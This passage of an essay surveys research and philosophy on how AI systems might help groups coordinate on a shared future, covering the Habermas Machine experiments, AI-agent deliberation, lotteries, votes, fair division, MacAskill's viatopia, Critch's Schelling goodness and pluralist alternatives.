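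6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner, and the system uses the critiques to draft and select new statements.
7. The participants rank the new statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The participants never talk to each other. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, the machine infers people's preferences among the drafts instead of asking for them. This lets it compare far more drafts than anyone would want to read. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

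The follow-up paper gives the Schulze method as an example of a suitable rule for counting votes. This method prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting their support, and if one option beats every other in head-to-head comparisons, the method always selects it. In the valley that option would be T, which C has no reason to back. The machine would propose T even if it predicted everyone's rankings perfectly. To prevent this, it would first have to discard any plan that left a group worse off than having no plan.

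### What the Habermas Machine achieved

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

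The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at fairly summarising the group's opinions or including the minority's view. The human mediators weren't professionals, so we can't tell from this result how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator.

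People's own positions also moved closer together. In the first of three main sets of groups, all five members took the same side in 22.8% of groups before the discussions and 38.6% afterwards. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, though opinions on Brexit didn't change.

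Across the three main sets of groups, people preferred the statements revised using critiques over the originals 64–68% of the time. The revisions also raised the weight given to minority opinions from 29%, which was the minority's average share of a group, to 36%.

These results are better evidence for the procedure than for having an AI run it. In an exploratory analysis, people's views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The researchers suggest that meeting each person privately and then offering a common text may be what reduces disagreement. The AI's clearest advantage is that it can do this in seconds, and perhaps for much larger groups. People could also learn to do more of the work themselves, and *Agora* (2026) presents a tool that uses AI characters to teach them how to find a consensus.

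In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest that the machine could serve 1,000 residents by dividing them into 100 tables of ten and finding a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statements at each stage. Tessler and colleagues haven't shown that this works, and they warn that trying to please a very large group could produce statements with almost no content.

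### Agreeing with a statement and acting on it

To measure endorsement, the researchers asked people whether they agreed with a statement, but a focal point depends on whether people expect one another to act on it. On Myerson's island of aggressive people, everyone might agree that they should all be friendly and still stay aggressive, because each expects the others to be aggressive. In the crown game, by contrast, Ben might think it absurd to choose Ana for her crown and still write her name.

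The procedure provides part of what a focal point needs. All five people see the same winning statement and know that their group's rankings selected it. But the participants had nothing to do together afterwards, and nobody lost anything if the others ignored the statement. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals for further discussion, not binding policies. They leave open whether people would accept and carry out such proposals in the long run, or even take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

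People can also agree with a statement because it is vague. All three groups in the valley might endorse "protect the farms and let the towns grow" while each assumes it means their own favourite plan. Such a statement would be like telling parachutists to meet at the crossroads when their map shows several.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, found signs of this problem on a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Each agent interviews its user, then writes opinions and ranks possible group statements while the user is away. The researchers compared the site's method with nine others on ten of the 140 deliberations it had hosted, using two language models as judges. The site's method produced the most representative statements, but on a five-point scale of how ready they were to put into practice, one judge scored them only 2.2 and the other 1.5. Asking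 a model to write one specific statement raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9.

The judges disagreed about whether specific statements were less representative. Taking each agent's point of view, they compared each method's statements with those from a simple baseline. One judge preferred the specific statements to the baseline's in only 26% of clear verdicts, compared with 62% for statements from the site's own method. For the other judge, the figures were 87% and 93%. So a more specific statement may lose a lot of support or hardly any, and finding out would require real users.

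The site also shows how an AI can create the appearance of agreement. Agents wrote more similar opinions when they did not first interview their users about the topic, though the comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written without a new interview began with the same four words. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. A proposal that suits these similar agents may therefore not suit the people they represent.

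### Comparing an AI with a lottery

If the groups in the valley already know that P, Q and R are acceptable, an AI has little to add. A fair lottery would serve them as well as S would, and people can check a coin or a die much more easily than they can check a language model.

The difficulty is deciding which options go into the lottery. Suppose A adds two slightly altered versions of its favourite, P, to the list, so that P or a near-copy has three chances in five of being drawn. A's average rises from 7 to 7.8, and the averages for B and C fall to 6.6. An AI could help by finding more options, removing the unacceptable ones and grouping near-copies. The final choice could then be made by lottery.

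There is also a moral argument for this division of labour. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to a kidney, Broome thinks they should have equal chances of getting it. He finds it implausible that a patient with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance at all, and recommends a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. By the same reasoning, an AI that always proposed the plan with the highest score could be unfair to people whose favourite came a close second.

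People may nevertheless pay more attention to an AI than to a random device. In experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants thought an AI could predict which of two options they would choose, but didn't think a random generator could. If they also believed the AI could predict other people, they might take its proposal as a sign of what the others would do. But the participants weren't trying to coordinate. A direct test would be to pay groups whose members make matching choices, give every group the same plan, and tell some groups that an AI had proposed it and others that a lottery had picked it.

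### Comparing an AI with a vote

A vote shows people what others actually chose, which an AI's prediction can't do. Predictions can also be wrong. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used a language model to predict people's positions on workplace policies from interviews, and it was right 82% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would be right about every member of a five-person group only 37% of the time, which would be a serious weakness if a plan needed everyone's support.

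Voters also know what they put on their ballots, but they may not know how an AI used what they told it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that people must be able to trace and challenge how the system represents them, even if they endorse the final text. Some people may refuse to take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The participants didn't see what an AI would produce, and seeing it might have changed their minds. But where a plan needs unanimous support, even one group that ignores the AI can leave everyone with nothing better than the disagreement outcome.

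But people can vote only on the options in front of them. An AI can search many drafts and let people vote on a few, as the Habermas Machine did. An AI might also help the losing side accept the result. Fulay and colleagues asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three policies, including a $30 minimum wage, and then always told them the decision had gone against them. Some participants first used a display that let them explore other people's predicted positions and listen to recordings of those people's experiences. The display raised their trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and their stated willingness to abide by it by 0.34, though the second estimate was much less certain.

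The researchers simulated the decisions in that experiment and selected the people in the display to match the result they planned to announce. So the participants put more trust in a decision that the group hadn't made. The experiment suggests that hearing from the other side can make a defeat easier to accept, but it didn't test whether people would accept an AI's proposal more readily than the result of an ordinary vote.

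### Comparing an AI with an equal split

When two people have equal claims to a sum of money, they hardly need an AI to suggest half each, because an equal split is already a focal point and anyone can check the arithmetic. A proposal can still displace it. In one of Schelling's puzzles, a mediator's proposal led people to write down unequal claims, though $8 each would also have added up to $16. However, the puzzle was informal, and the mediator in it was a person rather than an AI.

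*Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022) reviews research on how people judge the fairness of such divisions. In one experiment, participants cared most about how unequal the shares were, and less about whether anyone would prefer somebody else's share. In another, people thought an algorithm's division was fairer after they had a chance to change it. In a third, people considered algorithms as fair as humans at mechanical tasks, but less fair at tasks that required subjective judgement, as choosing a shared future surely would.

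An AI would be more useful when people disagree about what equality means, but they would also have more reason to mislead it. Suppose the AI asks each group in the valley how much a point is worth to them, then chooses the plan that does the most for whoever gains least. If everyone answers honestly, the AI proposes S. If A pretends that a point is worth only half as much to A as to the others, the AI proposes P, and A gets 9 points instead of 7.

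One defence is to ask only for rankings, so that nobody can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Tessler and colleagues give this as a reason for using rankings in the Habermas Machine. With T off the list, rankings would select S, which beats each of the other three plans by two to one. But people can lie about rankings too, and the researchers acknowledge that the machine's design relies on people ranking honestly.

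## The view that the right answer must come first

Even if everyone ranks the options honestly, an AI that counts their rankings learns only what they want now, and they may all want the wrong thing. Some people therefore think a group should find out which futures are best before it commits to one, since it may stop looking once it agrees.

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse make the main case for this worry in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They start from a claim they call "no easy eutopia", that without a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best futures, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the value humanity could achieve. They have high hopes for compromise, and they don't say people must settle every moral question before agreeing on anything. But if the range is that narrow, a group that picks a future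 just because everyone can live with it will probably pick one outside it.

### Why a good future might fall far short

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical response to the series of essays that defends this claim, describes the model behind it, in which the value of a future is the product of many factors, each greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The factors might include how a society treats animals and what kinds of digital minds it creates. If there are twenty factors and a society gets each of them 90% right, it achieves 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the value it could have had. If value were the average of the factors instead, the society would achieve 90%.

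A single bad mistake matters just as much. A society that scores 1% on one factor and 100% on the other nineteen gets 1% of the possible value if the factors are multiplied, but 95% if they are averaged.

People could make a mistake like this without hearing any complaints. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much of humanity's moral progress came from oppressed groups protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens slaughtered each day can't do that. Neither can people who never come to exist, and designers could make digital minds that never object to servitude. So a future could be acceptable to everyone who has a say in choosing it and still be terrible for others.

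MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now says 5–10%, mainly because he is more hopeful that people will aim at the best futures or move towards them through trade. These figures are personal judgements that no experiment could check.

### Convergence and trade

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Humanity might likewise reach a near-best future if most people came to hold the correct moral view and cared enough to act on it.

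MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will happen. People with different values now agree that health and wealth matter because both are useful for almost any purpose. With far more powerful technology, someone who values only pleasure might aim for a life of uniform bliss, while someone who values getting what you want would see little point in such a life because it has hardly any wants to satisfy. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could diverge as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

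Better advice would help with factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but it might not lead people to agree if they start from different values and have different ideas of how to reflect. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If no moral facts exist independently of what people think, it is hard to see why everyone would arrive at the same answers. If such facts do exist, they may seem so alien that people who learn them don't want to act on them.

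MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is more promising. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies.

People who want the same resources for different purposes have less to trade with each other. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other, yet each could probably make a better deal with Claudia.

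An AI good at finding settlements could help people discover such trades, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent delegates to make them easy to negotiate. They worry much more about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat some unless he gives her what she wants. Trade may also fail if only a few people have power, because it's possible that none of them will hold the correct view.

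### What an early agreement could cost

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about early lock-in, in which the people making the most important decisions can no longer bring about a near-best future even if they try. A binding agreement on a merely acceptable future could cause such lock-in.

Whether a group should risk waiting depends on what it would gain. Let the best future be worth 1, an acceptable future *a*, and failing to agree *d*. Suppose the group can settle for an acceptable future now, or keep looking, in which case it reaches the best future with probability *p* and otherwise fails to agree. Looking has the higher expected value if *p* + (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *a*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than (*a* − *d*)/(1 − *d*).

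| Value of the acceptable future | Value of failing to agree | Keep looking if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.05 | −1 | 52.5% |
| 0.90 | −1 | 95% |

If acceptable futures are typically worth 5% of the best one, as in the first row, even a small chance of something better justifies waiting rather than settling for the first acceptable one. In the second row, settling is sensible unless the group is nearly certain to succeed by waiting.

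The last two rows show why it matters that some futures are worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a product of positive factors cannot be negative, although people could easily create a future with negative value. If failing to agree might lead to a war as bad as the best future is good, a group could reasonably accept a poor settlement to avoid that war.

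The calculation assumes that settling now rules out anything better later. A group might avoid that by agreeing only on a state that keeps many good futures within reach, which MacAskill calls viatopia.

### A stricter test for "acceptable"

People who favour early agreement could reply that they never meant to accept anything at all. So far, a future has counted as acceptable if every party prefers it to the disagreement outcome. That standard is very low when the disagreement outcome is terrible, and a threat can lower it further. Once Alice makes her threat credible, Bob may prefer giving her everything to letting her carry it out, and a future in which she gets everything would then count as "acceptable".

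A stricter test could ignore threats and require that each party get at least a certain share of what it would have had in its own ideal future. Sometimes this test would be easy to meet. The two groups that divide up the galaxies could each get 99% of what they want, so both could insist on 90% and still agree.

Groups like Annie's and Bob's would find it much harder to reach a future acceptable to both. Suppose each group values only the temples built for its own god, and considers twice as many temples twice as good. If one group gets 60% of the resources, the other gets 40%, so no division can give both more than half of what they want. With ten such groups, no division can pass a test that requires every group to get more than 10%. A stricter test will more often leave people with no acceptable future.

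Each group would also have a reason to exaggerate how much it needs, because a plan that only just satisfies everybody gives the most to whoever demands the most. And the test protects only the parties who apply it. If none of them cares about chickens, they can all get 99% of what they want in a future that is terrible for chickens. To rule that out, they would need to know that chickens matter, which is the kind of moral question the stricter test was supposed to let them leave open.

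### When the truth is the focal point

Choosing well would be easier if everybody expected everybody else to choose the best future. Similarly, the players in Myerson's game with the picture of Lincoln answer truthfully because they expect one another to. Myerson notes that a prize of one cent would work as well as $100 if the players care only about money.

This depends on the players recognising the truth. They have to know who Lincoln was and understand the question. If the picture showed an actor they all mistook for Lincoln, they would press "Yes" and collect the same prize.

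The players' desire to match matters just as much. Myerson changes the rules so that a player earns $100 only by giving a different answer from both of the others. If everyone tells the truth, they all get nothing, while a player who lies alone gets $100. In the only equilibrium that treats the three players alike, each presses a button at random.

Choosing a future falls somewhere between these two games. People want to agree, but each would gain if the others believed her favourite was the best. They also have no equivalent of Lincoln's face, since the best future may look strange to all of them.

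### What very different civilisations would agree on

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Critch looks for moral answers that don't depend on a shared culture. He starts with a population and a question that has fixed answers, such as whether stealing is good or bad. In his thought experiment, each member answers separately, with little or no communication, and it is common knowledge that everyone is trying to give the population's most common answer. The most common answer is the population's Schelling answer.

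In what Critch calls the cosmic version, the population includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. To call something "Schelling-good" is to predict how these civilisations would answer in the imaginary game. Critch stresses that this differs from calling it good. The verdicts also hold only when all else is equal, so "lying is bad" means that lying counts against a plan, not that nobody should ever lie.

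Stealing is his main worked case. He defines it broadly as taking resources across another agent's boundaries without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument has four steps:

1. It is easy to see why a civilisation would condemn stealing, because its members need some stable expectations about resources to carry out their plans.
2. It is hard to imagine a successful civilisation that openly calls stealing good, because its members would have to spend so much on guarding what they had.
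3. Very different minds could notice this contrast, and could expect others to notice it too.
4. So civilisations that are trying to match will answer "bad".

A civilisation of thieves could give the same answer. Critch recalls communities where most people were having premarital sex, yet everyone would have known to call it "bad" if asked to match their neighbours' answers.

He argues that large populations make matching easier. If you have to meet one person in Paris and can't communicate, you might go to the Eiffel Tower. If ten strangers are also trying to join the largest group, you can be more confident in that choice, because one person's odd guess matters less. But this works only because you don't need everyone to turn up. In Myerson's crown game, one mismatch leaves everybody with nothing, so extra players make success less likely. A future that needs unanimous consent is more like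 the crown game.

One reader objected in the comments that a civilisation that robs outsiders would split the question in two, and would expect the answers "stealing from your own group is bad" and "stealing from other groups is good". Critch replied that groups also belong to a larger society, and that theft between groups damages that society in the same way.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, said he constantly shuts down AI coding agents and takes back their resources. A civilisation of agents that all served one superintelligence might do the same, and might never think of stealing as a moral issue. Critch answered that the wish to match is part of the imaginary game, so real civilisations don't need to have it. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why they would all play the game with his question instead of one that seemed more natural to them.

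A Parisian reader first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame, not the Eiffel Tower. When the reader gave Google's Gemini the problem, it answered with the tower in English and the square in French. Critch agreed that people belong to several populations at once and have to decide how much weight to give each population's answer.

Another commenter asked why anyone should act on these answers, and suggested that the Schelling answer to that question was to follow your own sense of morality. Critch thought this sounded reasonable. He defends Schelling-goodness as one consideration among others, partly because an agent that follows widely recognisable norms will more easily get others to cooperate.

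Critch also gives an example of how simple arguments can mislead. Suppose 10% of civilisations think something is good for a simple reason, 20% think it is bad for a simple reason, and 70% think it is good for a reason too complicated for us to understand. We might guess that the Schelling answer is "bad" when it is really "good". If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that the best futures depend on difficult questions, we could often make this mistake.

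Schelling-goodness might help a group rule out futures built on theft or conquest. It would be much less useful for choosing among the rest, because "stealing is bad" applies equally to all of them.

### Whether agreement can make a future right

Contractualists would question the idea of finding the right answer before people agree. *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes contractualism as the theory that an act is permissible if everyone it affects could reasonably agree to it. On this theory, an arrangement is right because people would agree to it, so there is no separate answer to find first.

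That doesn't make every real agreement right. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should aim for the agreement that rational people would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. Everyone must expect to do better than they would under their best alternative, and nobody may deceive, manipulate or coerce anyone else. People might go along with an AI's proposal even if none of these conditions is met.

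Since no system can work out the ideal agreement in most real cases, they suggest approximating it. An AI could apply a rule, simulate a negotiation or get the people themselves to negotiate. In one version of their proposal, it picks the method *m* that maximises

E[∏ᵢ Δ*uᵢ*(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)]

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement that the method produces, Δ*uᵢ* is what person *i* gains from it, and *C* is the cost of using the method. The AI multiplies the gains, as in Nash's bargaining rule, and subtracts the cost. A slow method is worth using if it improves the expected result by more than *C*. They consider real negotiation especially important in new situations with many parties. Choosing a shared future is surely such a situation.

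Psychologists and philosophers debated a related theory in 2026. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that much of human moral thinking consists of shortcuts for finding agreements that benefit everyone. This is a claim about how people think, so it could be true even if contractualism is the wrong account of what is right.

One of their examples shows how agreement can conflict with maximising value. Two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to agree. Nash's rule gives each person five tokens, for a total of $15.

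The gap can be much larger. Suppose ten people divide ten tokens, which are worth $100 each to one person and $1 each to the other nine. Nash's rule gives everyone one token, for a total of $109, while the largest possible total is $1,000, reached by giving that one person every token. MacAskill and Moorhouse might see a similar loss in a future that everyone had accepted. A contractualist could answer that nobody had lost anything they were entitled to, because the other nine would never have agreed to get nothing.

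In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier reply to the psychological theory by arguing that other moral theories could explain the same shortcuts. For example, people might use shortcuts because they can't calculate what would be best for everyone. If so, the shortcuts aren't evidence that morality is fundamentally about agreement.

Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory has trouble explaining people's moral judgements about animals and future generations. This problem is especially serious when choosing among futures, because the choice could affect far more animals and future people than there are people alive to negotiate. Bargaining also gives less to people with worse alternatives to a deal. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights.

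A commenter challenged Critch in a similar way, claiming that exploiting powerless beings was Schelling-good. Critch speculated that most beings would reject this because they would want protection in case they became powerless themselves. This argument might persuade someone who could lose her power, but it gives her less reason to protect chickens, since she will never become one.

### How much acceptable futures differ, and who can tell

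The case for finding the right answer first depends heavily on how the factors that make a future valuable combine. If they multiply and a society gets each one 90% right, it achieves 59% of the possible value with five factors, 12% with twenty, and about 10⁻²⁰ of it with 437. Nobody knows how many factors there are or whether they multiply.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think compromise will probably lead to a near-best future if there is a limit to how good a future can be and bad things don't count for much more than good ones. They are much less sure if value keeps growing with the resources that people devote to it. Two groups that both think a billion galaxies are a thousand times better than a million will find it hard to reach a compromise that satisfies both.

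A future with only a small fraction of the best future's value could still be wonderful to live in. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining such a future as barren. Our own world with all the pain and harm removed might achieve only a tiny part of the value that is possible. Many people would happily settle for that world, and refusing to gamble it on something far better wouldn't be an obvious mistake.

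An AI can ask people which futures they would accept. To say how much better one of those futures is than another, it would need answers to the moral questions on which people disagree. If the answers depend on each person's own values, there may be no single best future. Even if they don't, a sufficiently capable AI might find the best future but be unable to explain why it is best. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People might follow the AI's proposal anyway, as Myerson's players follow the crown, but then they would follow a much worse proposal just as readily.

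## The view that no single future should be chosen

A bad proposal does more harm if everyone has to follow it. Some writers would avoid that danger by not choosing a single future. They might let communities keep living by different values, or put off the choice until people are wiser.

### A patchwork of communities

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, defend lasting diversity. They question what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on one correct set of values. They think much research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act on human goals and values, relies on this assumption without stating it. They compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get an equally consistent geometry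 that better suits the surface of a sphere.

They doubt the axiom partly because some disagreements persist however much education, information or time people have. They also point out that people learn their community's rules without learning what each rule is for. A community may punish people as severely for breaking a silly rule as for breaking one that holds the community together, so someone who grew up there can't easily tell which of its rules outsiders would accept.

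Groups that have to make decisions now consist of ordinary people, who continue to disagree. Their disagreement doesn't show that ideal reasoners would disagree, since nobody has ever observed an ideal reasoner.

Leibo and colleagues borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a huge quilt of many colours. Communities are the patches, and conventions, norms and institutions are the stitches. Traffic laws let strangers with different destinations share a road. Someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because she accepts the court's authority. Other people obey laws they dislike out of habit, self-interest or fear of punishment.

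Myerson's taxi driver and passenger also get along because of what they expect from each other, whatever their values. Leibo and colleagues want many such expectations, which can differ from place to place.

Leibo and colleagues contrast this with AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people were better informed and closer to their own ideals. In the comments on a forum version of the paper, one reader objected that Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's wishes agreed and wouldn't force agreement. Leibo and colleagues replied that someone would have to estimate where the wishes agreed, and would do so from inside one culture.

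Another reader suggested aiming for whatever outcome people would be happiest with in hindsight. The reply was that people can't coordinate around something they will only know afterwards. The reader answered that he had meant a standard for comparing outcomes, and that it looked feasible to estimate. An AI could publish its estimate, and people could coordinate on that. But some groups would probably think the estimate misrepresented them and would have the same reasons to resist it as any other proposal.

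### What AI systems would do

Leibo and colleagues recommend giving AI systems much more information about the setting where people use them. They also think communities should be able to adapt the systems to their own norms, and that the systems should keep learning from approval and criticism. They recommend that users, developers, platforms and regulators share authority over the systems.

A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant for comedy writers, but not from one for technical support. An assistant that had to suit both settings would end up bland, however capable it was. Tessler and colleagues have a similar worry about statements written to please very large groups.

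Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) adopt similar principles in *Positive Alignment* but worry more about where the systems come from. Leibo and colleagues accept that many specialised systems could start from one general model, whose developer would maintain basic safety rules. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a developer creates a bottleneck by building in a single set of values before anyone else adapts the model. They would prefer several general models with different influences.

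*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that an assistant shouldn't simply agree when a user makes a contested claim about values. If it changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it had a reason or was just being agreeable. That might ease Goldhaber's worry about advisers that reinforce what their users already believe.

### Viatopia

MacAskill also thinks committing to a final future now would be a mistake, but still hopes people will find a near-best one. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes aiming for an intermediate state of society that is on track for such a future, whatever it turns out to be. He compares this to lost adventurers climbing to higher ground before deciding where to go.

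MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians try to describe the ideal society and build it, but later generations have usually found their ideals appalling. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this won't be enough if superintelligent AI creates many huge problems at once, because people will need some way of deciding which to tackle first.

His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes things useful for almost any future, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes conditions for choosing well. People should keep many futures possible, reflect on their values and organise their debates so that better arguments win over time. These arrangements should be hard to overturn.

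A footnote to the forum version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from here. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. If the bad outcome were worth −50, the expected value would be 40 and the society would not qualify.

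This definition doesn't require a society to keep its options open. A society that had irrevocably committed itself to a near-best future would also pass the numerical test. MacAskill recommends openness because we don't yet know which futures are near-best.

One way to create a viatopia might be the long reflection, MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord's term for a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good society would be. MacAskill now adds that this period might not have to last long if superintelligent AI could do much of the thinking. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that he also compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, where delegates locked in a process for making decisions and left room for experiment.

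In an interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill said he prefers to keep power distributed, whereas some people who worry about catastrophe would like a very small number of actors to guide humanity through the danger. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and that people reflect better when others can challenge them.

Viatopia depends more on debate than the patchwork does, because MacAskill wants the better arguments to win, while Leibo and colleagues expect deep disagreements to last. Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough that everyone accepted it. If Leibo and colleagues are right, nobody should count on that. Even without such a breakthrough, the safety and abundance on MacAskill's list would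 be worth having.

### Choices that each community can make alone

Suppose the plans for the valley concern only schools, and each group can run its own. A can follow P, B can follow Q and C can follow R, and each gets 9. The same three choices left them with 2 each when they needed a single plan. Here nobody has to guess what the others will do, so the groups don't need a focal point. An AI that persuaded them all to adopt S would leave each group 2 points worse off.

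MacAskill mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", which applies a version of this idea to whole ways of life. In it, different communities pursue different visions of utopia, people can leave their community whenever they like, and nobody can impose their vision on others.

Even these communities have to agree on some things. A pupil who hates A's school can leave only if B or C will take her. Outsiders also have to accept that A's schools are A's business, and they won't if they think A is mistreating children. One reader of Leibo and colleagues couldn't reconcile the quilt with the conviction that some practices are atrocities that nobody should compromise with. The paper allows for widely held prohibitions on extreme acts such as war crimes, though it treats them as practical rules that protect coexistence and not as timeless truths. The communities would still need to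 agree on which acts to prohibit.

### Sharing one river

Now suppose the groups depend on one river, which provides 12 units of water a year. A has twice as many people as B or C. C did half the work of building the dam, and A and B did a quarter each. Here are three ways to divide the water:

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for each group | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal shares for each person | 6 | 3 | 3 |
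| Shares in proportion to work | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Leibo and colleagues note that some cultures understand fairness as equal division, while others understand it as rewarding effort, meeting needs or upholding a social hierarchy. Suppose A's custom is to count people, B's is to count groups and C's is to reward work. If each group takes what it sincerely considers its fair share, A takes 6 units, B takes 4 and C takes 6, for a total of 16 units from a river that has only 12.

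Once the groups agree on a division, each can use its own water as it likes. Property rules often turn one shared resource into several separate ones in this way. But the groups must choose the division together, and each prefers a different rule, so they face another mixed-motive game.

Some things are even harder to divide. The lake behind the dam can have only one water level at a time, so the groups can't each choose their own. They could take turns, but they would have to agree on a schedule.

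Leibo and colleagues discuss a much larger example, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing human extinction. Nearly everyone may support this in the abstract, but a real plan has to specify which sacrifices are acceptable and which parts of human life people most need to preserve. They describe two obstacles to collective action. Groups may hold back at first because they doubt others will join. Later, each may try to benefit while leaving the sacrifices to everyone else.

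A focal point could help the groups get started, if each would join once it expected the others to. It couldn't stop them from shirking afterwards, for the same reason that a coin toss couldn't make the players in Aumann's prisoner's dilemma cooperate. The groups would also need penalties or rewards that made it worthwhile to keep contributing.

### Settling disputes between communities

If group B accuses group A of taking too much water, A's elders may rule for A while B's court rules for B. Each group has followed its own conventions, but the dispute remains. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker and the couple may belong to communities with opposite norms, but one sale can't follow both sets of norms.

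Shared procedures, the "stitches" that join people with different values, are very important to the patchwork view. Political opponents, for example, can pass laws together without agreeing on values, but they have to follow the same procedure.

The groups don't need one procedure for the whole world, though. Groups A and B could agree on one arbitrator, and B and C on another. Similarly, neighbouring countries that drive on different sides of the road need an arrangement only at their shared border. This could work well until a dispute involved all three groups. If the two arbitrators gave B conflicting orders, the groups would need a rule about which order took priority.

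Developers face a similar problem when they set basic rules for an AI that many communities use. Laukkonen and colleagues describe attempts to involve the public. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic recruited 1,000 demographically representative people to draft principles, then used them to train a model. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed parts of its guidelines, but it kept the final decision and rejected some suggestions as too risky, including one to allow erotica.

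Laukkonen and colleagues admit that when values are fundamentally opposed, AI designers have to choose between them. They would start from values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism. A community that puts collective stability first might see that choice as one more vision imposed from outside.

### Staying open is also a proposal

People who favour a common proposal can reply that "keep the future open" is itself a common proposal. It also has several versions. One reader of MacAskill's essay suggested relying on markets, with governments preventing monopolies and taxing harm to others. Ord objected, as Basu might, that an economically efficient outcome can still leave one person thriving and eight billion miserable. Communities that all agreed to keep the future open could also still get in each other's way. For example, one that expected free markets might start buying up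 land that another, planning a long reflection, wanted everyone to leave alone.

Waiting can also fail if only some people wait. If A and B put off building while C builds on the best land in the valley, C has decided for all of them.

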